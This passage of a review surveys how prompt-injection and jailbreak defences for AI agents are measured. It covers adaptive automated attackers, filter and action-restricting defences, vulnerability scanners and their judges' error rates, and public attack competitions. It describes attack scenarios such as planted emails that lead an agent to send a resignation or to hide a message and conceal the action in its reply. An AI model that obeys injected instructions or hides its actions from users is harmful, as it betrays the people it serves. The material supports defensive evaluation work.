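The study includes one direct comparison of people and software, covering 29 scenarios. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot yet rely entirely on automated methods. That was reasonable in 2025, but the study compared a large group of people with a single run of the software, which might have done better with several independent runs. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than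 the search attack.

### Replications, and defences that have held up

Two studies from June 2026 repeated the comparison with weaker attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker whose only feedback was how often its planted text had succeeded. The attacker had no information about which defence was in place or what the user would ask, and it had six rounds to improve each attack.

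Static tests still overstated the protection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Both PIGuard rates are far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured for the same filter with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differed, so the gap does not isolate the effect of feedback and budget, but it suggests that they matter a great deal.

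Attacks succeeded much more often when the user described the task less precisely. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups: requests that specify everything, requests that leave details such as an amount to an outside document, and requests that let the document determine the action, such as doing everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, the attacker succeeded 17.3% of the time in the first group and 54.2% in the last. When the user has asked the agent to take instructions from a document, as in asking the email assistant to answer a message with whatever its sender wants, a planted instruction can pass for ordinary content. A test set made up of precise requests would probably understate the risk.

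Defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better than filters. Ma and colleagues tested four:

- CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that outside text cannot trigger a sensitive action.
- Progent limits which tools the agent may use for the user's request.
- DRIFT also limits the agent's actions, but relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

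Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time in all three groups of requests. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. The adaptive attacker still more than doubled the success rate of static attacks against DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because DRIFT's model-based component can be fooled. These results fit David C's argument that safeguards should sit in the software around the model.

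Such protection usually makes the agent less useful. CaMeL reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. With DRIFT, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of its tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most seven percentage points. *AutoDojo* and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test of ROPE would be more convincing.

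Progent's developers had already tested it against adaptive attacks on the language model that updates its rules, an obvious weak point in an otherwise predictable system. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites their reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. In *AutoDojo*, the rate against Progent was 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini. These rates are low, but neither the developers' tests nor *AutoDojo* gave the attacker the budget and feedback that defeated the filters.

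The other June study, by Hofer and colleagues, tested attacks on models without added defences, using 80 pairs of user tasks and malicious tasks. The best attack succeeded in about 5% of tries against GPT-5, but over four independent runs it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs.

Attacks did not always carry over to new targets. Hofer and colleagues developed some attacks with access to a small open model's weights, and these succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their attacks designed to work across many tasks never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel setting, which they had not used during development. In contrast, CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had transferred well to new settings. The studies differ in too many ways to show why their results diverged, but a team should not assume that attacks developed on a substitute model will reveal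 weaknesses in the real one.

### Results on newer models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the static attacks in public benchmarks no longer worked on leading models. Developers have since built stronger automated attackers to test and train new models.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the later stages of training its main models. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. This reverses the result of the 29-scenario comparison, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. They also compared average success rates, and the human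 average includes beginners.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the same competition setting, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded attack from the human competitors, after the researchers corrected one grading error. It did worse on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training, where its average resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Noise in the grading explains some of the shortfall. Even so, a tester who only replayed the human attacks would have given a perfect score to a model with substantial weaknesses.

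The figure of less than 4% is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 had trained against the attacker used to measure it. An unfamiliar attacker of similar strength would be a harder test.

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models with groups of AI agents that shared notes while searching for an attack. They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data when the user had asked to book a tutor. Using harmless actions separates a model's ability to ignore outside instructions from its ability to recognise harm. The table shows, for each of four models, the share of scenarios in which it resisted every attempt.

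| Target model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked completely secure against the weaker attacker but failed in about a third of the scenarios against the stronger one with the full budget. So even an adaptive test can give false reassurance if the attacker is too weak. The three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

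The scenarios probably make the models look more vulnerable than they would be in a finished product. A model may follow a harmless instruction and still refuse a dangerous one, although Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful result. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, within 25 queries each. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in two. The smaller test used different tasks, a different attacker and a much lower query budget, so the low success rate does not measure the effect of the outside defences alone.

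Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that human red teaming may be close to its limit on the newest models, because attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, that figure comes from replaying existing attacks, which are static even though people wrote them, so it does not show how often people would succeed if they could adapt their attacks to the new models.

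Anthropic has reported some of the lowest attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the company's figures for Claude Opus 5, including no successful attacks in 129 browser-use scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By the 3/n rule, the attackers in the browser test might still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios, and the rule gives no limit for stronger attackers.

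Developers have begun to describe the attackers used in their tests as well as the scores. Anthropic, for example, reported that its internal adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment when it tested an earlier version of its browser extension. The results for Gemini 4 Argon suggest that developers should also state how capable the attacking model was. The team behind the email assistant should repeat its tests when a much stronger attacking model becomes available, even if the assistant has not changed.

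## Measurements of automated testing tools

Few companies can train their own automated attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Most run someone else's scanner, often a free one. The reliability of its report depends on how well its attacks work and how often its judge is wrong. Researchers have measured both.

### How a scanner works

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) describe the tools' shared design in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. The scanner sends test inputs to the target, which may be a bare model or a whole application. A judge then decides whether each answer shows a weakness, and the scanner compiles the results into a report. Each kind of attack has its own judge because a leaked password looks nothing like malicious code.

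Test inputs can come from a fixed list or from a model. A fixed list takes few resources to use and makes results comparable, but a published list becomes less useful if developers train their models against it. A model that writes inputs during the test can adapt them to the application. Giskard, for example, reads a description of the target, generates requirements for its behaviour and writes prompts to test them. Some tools also hold a conversation, choosing each message based on the target's last reply.

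Judges also fall into two types. A string-matching judge looks for particular words or patterns, such as phrases typical of a refusal. It is fast, and the reason for each verdict is easy to see. A model judge classifies the answer according to written instructions, often taking the prompt into account as well. It can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but it may misapply its instructions, and the reasons for its verdicts are harder to check.

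The free scanner garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, began with mostly fixed lists of prompts. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design modelled on Nmap, a program that sends data to computers on a network and analyses their responses. In garak, a "probe" sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, a "detector" checks the answers, and a "buff" alters the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project page for the current version (0.18.0), the tool now has more than 190 probes, some adaptive, and can test whole applications.

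By default, garak generates five answers to each prompt. If the answers are independent, this gives only about a 10% chance of catching a weakness that appears in one answer out of fifty, so a team that cares about rare failures needs to generate more.

PyRIT is a toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the current version (1.2.1) includes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a Python framework for building custom attacks. It can also test a finished application by operating it through a web browser. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, one model writes the messages and a second model determines after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. A mistake by the second model can therefore end an attack too early as well as distort the score. Bullwinkel and colleagues report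 that PyRIT moved their team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

Running several of these tools together is awkward because they often need conflicting versions of the same software. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) solved this for 14 open-source tools by packaging them in one container, a self-contained software environment. The collection, from the data company Databricks, includes garak, PyRIT and a scanner for pickle files. Kaplan and colleagues compared it with MITRE ATLAS and call its coverage comprehensive, but the comparison shows only that it has at least one tool for each of six broad areas, such as prompt injection and data leakage. They did not measure how many weaknesses the tools find.

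### Four scanners on the same models

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu made the first hands-on comparison of such scanners in the second half of 2024. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts. Even for the same type of attack on the same model, the results differed widely. The table shows each scanner's jailbreak success rates, as scored by its own judge. The margin of error estimates how far the judge's mistakes could shift the rate.

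| Scanner | Main type of judge | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success, Command R | Reported success, GPT-4o | Margin of error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | String matching | 802 | 73% | 55% | 16.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | Pattern matching | 251 | 51% | 49% | 14.3 points |
| PyRIT | Model | 310 | 8% | 9% | 8.9 points |
| Giskard | Model | 90 | 57% | 8% | 3.1 points |

A team that ran only PyRIT's single-message jailbreaks would have thought GPT-4o fairly resistant, while a team that ran only garak would have thought it very vulnerable. The judges' mistakes probably do not explain the whole gap, because the rates are still 38% for garak and 18% for PyRIT when garak's is at the bottom of its margin and PyRIT's is at the top. The tools sent different attacks, and garak's published jailbreaks seem to have worked better than the ones PyRIT's model wrote.

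This is consistent with the evidence that adaptive attacks are stronger, because a model can write new prompts without using the target's replies. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, which do use them, succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o, though there were only 20 attacks.

Brokman and colleagues checked the judges by labelling more than 1,000 answers by hand. They found errors in all four tools. Garak did worst, with an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's judge was the most reliable overall.

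The 37% error rate shows how badly a scanner's judge can do, but it is not a typical rate for today's garak. It is the highest of 40 results, one for each combination of scanner, type of attack and model. If the hand-labelled answers were spread evenly, each result would rest on only about 25 of them, and the highest of 40 such noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The tools have also changed a great deal since 2024.

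The individual mistakes are more informative, because later judges could easily repeat them. One string-matching judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the answer lacked a colon that the judge expected. A model judge counted an answer that first refused and then complied as a refusal, even though it had identified the second half as harmful. In a fourth case, a model generated an unwarranted requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, and the judge then marked a good refusal as a failure for not doing so.

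Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for judges. If a scanner's judge fell below this minimum for some class of weakness, the scanner could not be described as testing for that class, however many attacks it contained. This seems sensible, since a scanner with strong attacks and a poor judge can break into a system and still report no weaknesses.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a report

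Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts on the email assistant, and 100 of them succeed. Its judge misses 37% of the successes, as in the worst case above, and wrongly flags 10% of the failures, a rate chosen for illustration. The scanner then reports 153 hits, of which 63 are real and 90 are false, and misses the other 37 real successes.

The reported success rate is 15.3% instead of 10%, and 59% of the hits are false. The same judge produces quite different distortions on weaker and stronger systems:

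| Real successes in 1,000 attempts | Real successes caught | False hits | Reported success rate | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 10.5% | 94% |
| 100 | 63 | 90 | 15.3% | 59% |
| 500 | 315 | 50 | 36.5% | 14% |

This judge makes a secure system look worse than it is and an insecure one look better, with the two kinds of mistake cancelling out when about 21% of attempts succeed. It also understates improvement. If the developer reduced the real success rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by only about a third, from 15.3% to 10.5%.

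A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the overall figure. If r is the reported success rate, f the share of failures wrongly flagged and m the share of successes missed, the real rate is

(r − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, this gives (0.153 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.37 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is correct. But the formula does not identify which hits are real, so someone still has to read all 153. Reading them would not reveal the 37 missed successes, which are among the 847 answers that the judge passed. A random sample of 100 of those answers would contain about four missed successes. Teams should therefore check the hits and a sample of the passes.

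### Newer studies of judges

The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same across tests. *AVISE*, an open-source testing framework from the University of Oulu, provides evidence that they may not. Its developers ran 25 scripted conversations on each of nine models, first with an attacking model that adapted the messages to the target's replies and then with the scripts unchanged. The same small model judged both sets, and the developers checked its verdicts by hand.

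With the adaptive attacker, the judge reported 113 hits, of which 12 were false, and missed 7 of the 108 real successes. With the fixed scripts, it reported 60 hits, of which 44 were false, and missed 3 of the 19 real successes. False hits made up a larger share of the hits with the fixed scripts partly because there were fewer real successes to find, as in the worked example. The judge also wrongly flagged a larger share of failures, 21% compared with 10%. *AVISE* attributes this to conversations that drifted from the fixed scripts and produced answers that the judge's instructions did not cover.

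Using the judge's errors in the adaptive test to correct the results of the fixed test would have given an estimated success rate of 20%, but the real rate was 8%. The errors also obscured the advantage of adapting. The adaptive attacker succeeded about twice as often as the fixed scripts by the judge's labels, but nearly six times as often by the human labels. Nemotron 3 Nano looked like the most vulnerable of the nine models to the fixed scripts, with 13 hits in 25 attempts, but 12 were false.

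*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge by giving eight judges the same answers, taken from one type of attack on two older Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled all 1,040 answers and found 48 successful attacks. The table shows how four of the judges did.

| Judge | Reported hits | False hits | Real successes missed |
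|---|---|---|---|
| String matching for refusals | 68 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 65 | 20 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation (content filter) | 58 | 45 | 35 |

OpenAI Moderation gives a success rate of 5.6%, close to the 4.6% from the human labels, but only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged were real successes. An overall rate can therefore be nearly right even when most of the flags are wrong. The filter classifies the answer without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for most of the successes it missed.

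The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between models. Human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3, but OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable and the HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, although the HarmBench difference could easily be due to chance. The scoring threshold also affected the measured success rate. One model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 was enough to count as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

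Some of these disagreements are about definitions. One model responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged and two others treated as a parody. Whether the story counts as a successful attack depends on whether the tester wants to know if the model complied or if anyone could use the answer to do harm. Wan and colleagues found that only five of 76 papers on red teaming developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Their human labels also reflect one person's judgement, so they are a reference point more than a correct answer.

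The model judge whose instructions stated explicit criteria agreed most closely with the human labels. This suggests that a team can improve a judge considerably by defining success in its instructions, though the judges' instructions also differed in other ways.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) claims that model judges do only slightly better than chance when they assess the results of attacks. In the study, people rated as harmful only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 answers that one model judge had flagged as harmful. Four other model judges did poorly on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

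The sample contains only answers that a judge had already flagged, so it excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are close to chance on everything a model writes, but it does apply to the answers a team reads after a scan, which a judge has also flagged.

Some attacks benefit from the judge's mistakes, according to the same study. One of them tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false hit, even if the model refuses every time. Teams need repeated attempts to find rare weaknesses, but these also produce false alarms, so a person should confirm any success that appears once in many attempts.

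Model judges seem to do better when they can examine what an agent did instead of just what it wrote. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge with evidence of the agent's actions was compared with people who had not seen its verdicts. They agreed on 96 of 100 randomly selected test runs, and all four disagreements were false alarms by the judge. The sample is small and comes from one set of tasks, but the result is plausible because what an agent did is a question of fact.

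### Limits that garak's developers acknowledge

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner, garak, cannot assess a model comprehensively, because nobody can list every possible weakness of even one model. They intend it to support human assessment and consider it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark.

They also acknowledge that failures are hard to recognise automatically. A detector that looks for known phrases will miss failures that take a new form. Model outputs vary so much that measuring a detector's accuracy precisely may require new human labels for each model. The later results from *AVISE* support this, since one judge's accuracy changed considerably when only the attack changed.

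The third limit is scope. According to the 2024 paper, garak measures how easily someone can get a model to behave in certain ways, and leaves out problems in the wider system, such as code execution and weak access controls. Garak has since expanded to cover applications with tools and guardrails, and attacks on software that uses a model's output. But it still works by sending prompts and checking the responses. If the email assistant gave a polite and correct reply while also forwarding a message to an outsider, a detector that read only the reply would miss the leak.

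In 2024 all of garak's probes were in English. This limit is less important now because the current version can translate prompts before sending them.

### Attackers that learn, and agents that run the tools

Newer tools try to overcome the first limit by searching for attacks not on any list. OpenAI built one for its Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach a language model to write prompt injections.

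OpenAI's attacking model can try an attack in a simulation of the browser agent before committing to it. The simulator returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning, which the model uses to revise the attack text and try again. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over criminals, and customers cannot repeat the test under the same conditions.

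OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

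This is good evidence that an automated attacker can find weaknesses that a human team has missed, which a scanner with a fixed list is poorly suited to do. It is weaker evidence about how many remain. OpenAI makes the product under test, and the announcement gives no success rates, number of attempts or comparison of costs with human testers.

Dreadnode, a security company, has built an agent that chooses attacks, runs them and writes the report. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from a library of more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It does not learn new attacks through training. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who all work for Dreadnode, tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*.

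The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, without anyone writing code, and reported a success rate of 85%. The detailed results do not support that figure. They list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of attacks), 20 partial jailbreaks and 253 refusals. The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings", 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined. The report also rates exactly 152 findings as low severity, so the 85% probably counts 152 refusals as successes.

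Even the 60% figure depends on the verdicts of Kimi K2, the same model that wrote the attacks, and Dheekonda and colleagues report no human check of the results. They acknowledge that model judges can exaggerate severity or misclassify answers, and their software lets a person overrule a verdict and then recalculates the totals. A team should review the verdicts and correct any errors this way before relying on the report. The agent also labels each finding with the matching OWASP, ATLAS and NIST categories, which saves paperwork but could make a false finding look more authoritative.

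The tool probably saves labour, because choosing, configuring and combining attacks by hand takes time. However, the claim that it turns weeks of work into hours comes from the company's own experience, not from a comparison with human testers doing the same job. Dheekonda and colleagues also say they have not formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. Their test covered a limited range of attacks on a bare model, and they expect a full assessment to take days.

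Both tools reduce the first of garak's limits, but neither removes it. OpenAI's attacker can invent strategies, but it searches only for prompt injections against one agent. Dreadnode's tool has a large catalogue, which its developers agree can never be complete.

Recognising failures is still difficult, and stronger attackers may make it more so. An attacker that learns from a judge's scores can learn to fool the judge, as Nasr and colleagues found when their attacker exploited a quirk of language models. For an agent such as the email assistant, the best remedy is to check its actions with ordinary software, as AgentDojo does. Jailbreaks are harder to check this way because the harm is in the text itself.

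The limit on scope has changed least. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Dreadnode's case study reports a test of access controls, so the email assistant would still need the separate permission check with test accounts.

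## Public attack competitions

Scanners and automated attackers can try only the kinds of attack that their makers or training equipped them for. A public competition draws on a much larger pool of ideas. It gives anyone who signs up the same targets and often pays for successes. It also records every attempt, which makes it possible to compare people who typed their attacks by hand with people who wrote scripts.

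### Crucible: scripts against typing

Crucible is a free website run by Dreadnode, the company whose red-teaming agent attacked Llama Scout. Each challenge is a small application built around a language model, and a player typically wins by extracting a hidden string called a flag. This avoids most of the problems with judges, because it is clear whether a player has found the flag.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The median user made 18 attempts, and one user made 37,698. Of all users, 41% never solved a challenge.

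To compare methods, Mulla and colleagues treated each pairing of a user with a challenge as one case.

| Method | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

Cases with any automation had a combined success rate of 69.5%, almost 22 percentage points higher than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation significantly outperforms manual work and that too few people use it. Dreadnode sells automated testing, so it has a stake in that conclusion.

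The gap is real, but it may not measure the effect of automation, because users chose their own methods. Someone who can write a script to attack a model is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor, and might also have done better by hand. The difficulty of the challenges does not explain the gap, since the automated cases had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. However, on several challenges only a handful of people used automation.

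The success rate for mixed methods was 14 points lower than for automation alone, probably because people switch methods when their first one fails, so the mixed cases include more of the difficult ones, rather than because adding manual work lowers the success rate. Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining the two.

Mulla and colleagues also had to work out afterwards who had used automation. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models for the less obvious sessions. One language model identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881. They put a whole case in the automated group if it included even one automated session, even if the user found the answer by hand. They counted a user who sent three messages and left as a manual failure.

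Persistence probably also explains part of the gap. The paper gives an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session, but the second figure cannot be right, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, or about nine times the manual average. One automated session failed 613 times to get a protected table out of a database chatbot and succeeded on the next attempt.

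People who succeeded by hand were often faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. (The paper describes this as 5.2 times faster, but the medians differ by a factor of nearly eight.) One player needed only 12 attempts to get a flag by making the request look innocent. But the recorded times run from the first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so they could include time spent writing a script. The labelling rule also favoured manual work in this comparison, because a script that succeeded within ten requests would have counted as manual. And as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, few people bother to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes.

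Most importantly, people chose the line of attack, wrote the scripts and often revised them after reading the replies. Crucible's results therefore compare people who used scripts with people who did not, and provide little evidence about a scanner running without a person. They do suggest that a tester with a promising idea should automate the variations. Measuring the benefit would require randomly assigning testers to methods and giving them equal time. The human study in *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which participants as a group beat the automated search, did not do that either.

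### The 2025 agent competition

Crucible's challenges mostly involve getting a model to reveal something. In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan held a month-long competition in which participants tried to make agents take harmful actions. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the competition offered $171,800 in prizes and drew 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 anonymous models. Of these attempts, 62,000 succeeded.

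About one attempt in 29 succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan. However, a summary of Zou's talk about the competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a success rate of 100%. The figures are compatible if the 100% means that every agent failed at least once. A developer can truthfully report that a model resisted 98% of attempts even though competitors found ways to break it.

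The talk also gives a first indication of how often attacks transfer, reporting that 15% to 50% of them worked on other models. A later competition examined this in much more detail.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In late 2025, Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of these attempts succeeded.

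Each scenario starts with a conversation in which a user has given an agent an ordinary task. The attacker controls part of one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it writes code, and in 8 it operates a computer through its screen. One scenario closely resembles the email assistant. The user asks for urgent messages. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

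In most scenarios the attacker had to trigger the harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Ordinary code checked the action, and a model judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it for this one.

Excluding a pilot round with four scenarios, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% figure might not realise that Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had failed in more than a third of the scenarios.

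The requirement for concealment also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those satisfied the model judge, for an overall rate of 8.5%. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.5 performed the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If an email assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger and then tells its user, the user can respond sooner, but the stranger still has the file. The higher figures are more relevant to a team worried about that outcome.

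Several developers of the tested models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design the competition or contributed to the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution, although Gray Swan built the scenarios and wrote the report, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, so a lack of attention probably does not explain the low attack success rates.

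### What the attackers could see

Participants had far more access than a stranger who emails the agent. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and see which tools the agent had already used. They also knew the exact action they had to trigger. They saw the agent's response after each attempt and could revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

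The organisers also asked some suppliers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Such protection can have a large effect. VentureBeat reports that in a separate test on coding tasks, Anthropic's safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's per-attempt success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%.

Dziemian and colleagues rightly say that their rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. A competition also cannot show how many criminals are trying, which products they choose or what they hope to gain. The researchers call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, but this is too strong. The rates average over beginners, experts and early drafts, so a skilled attacker with the same access could do much better. The denominator also includes attempts that participants never submitted for judging, and any of those that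 worked would count as failures.

The rules also restricted what participants could find. Each scenario fixed where the attacker's text would appear and which action counted as a success, and the agent had only one turn to act. Nobody could win by finding a missing permission check, poisoning the training data or planting an instruction that took effect a week later. The team behind the email assistant could use the results to help choose a model, but would learn nothing from them about its own software.

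Comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute rates, because every model faced similar conditions, although most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 had it on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because they allow such comparisons, and partly because people keep inventing attacks after models have learned to resist the known ones. CAISI helped with the analysis, so its recommendation is not independent.

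### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

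Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that works on a resistant model exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks work only on models with weaker training. That is plausible, but the scenarios may explain part of the pattern. All the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came from a minority of scenarios, and these may have been the easiest for every model. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which would make attacks look more transferable.

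A stronger test would compare attacks on different models within the same scenario and run each attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when repeated on the same model.

Even so, the asymmetry means that a tester with a limited budget can learn more from attacks that have worked against a resistant model than from a larger collection that has worked only against weak ones. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that automated attacks developed on a small open model rarely worked on leading models.

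Some attacks also worked across very different tasks. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their text. One family of 63, all written by a single participant using almost the same template, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Filters that recognise this template would stop the whole family, but not a new one, so Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

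### Capability and resistance

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31), but with so few models, this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3).

A model's capability is only loosely linked to its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, resistance rose with capability, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

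The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A standard calculation for 13 models gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with both a strong negative correlation and no correlation. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so there are fewer than 13 independent comparisons. Buyers can more safely conclude that a high score on a capability test is not a substitute for a security test.

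### Why successes kept accumulating

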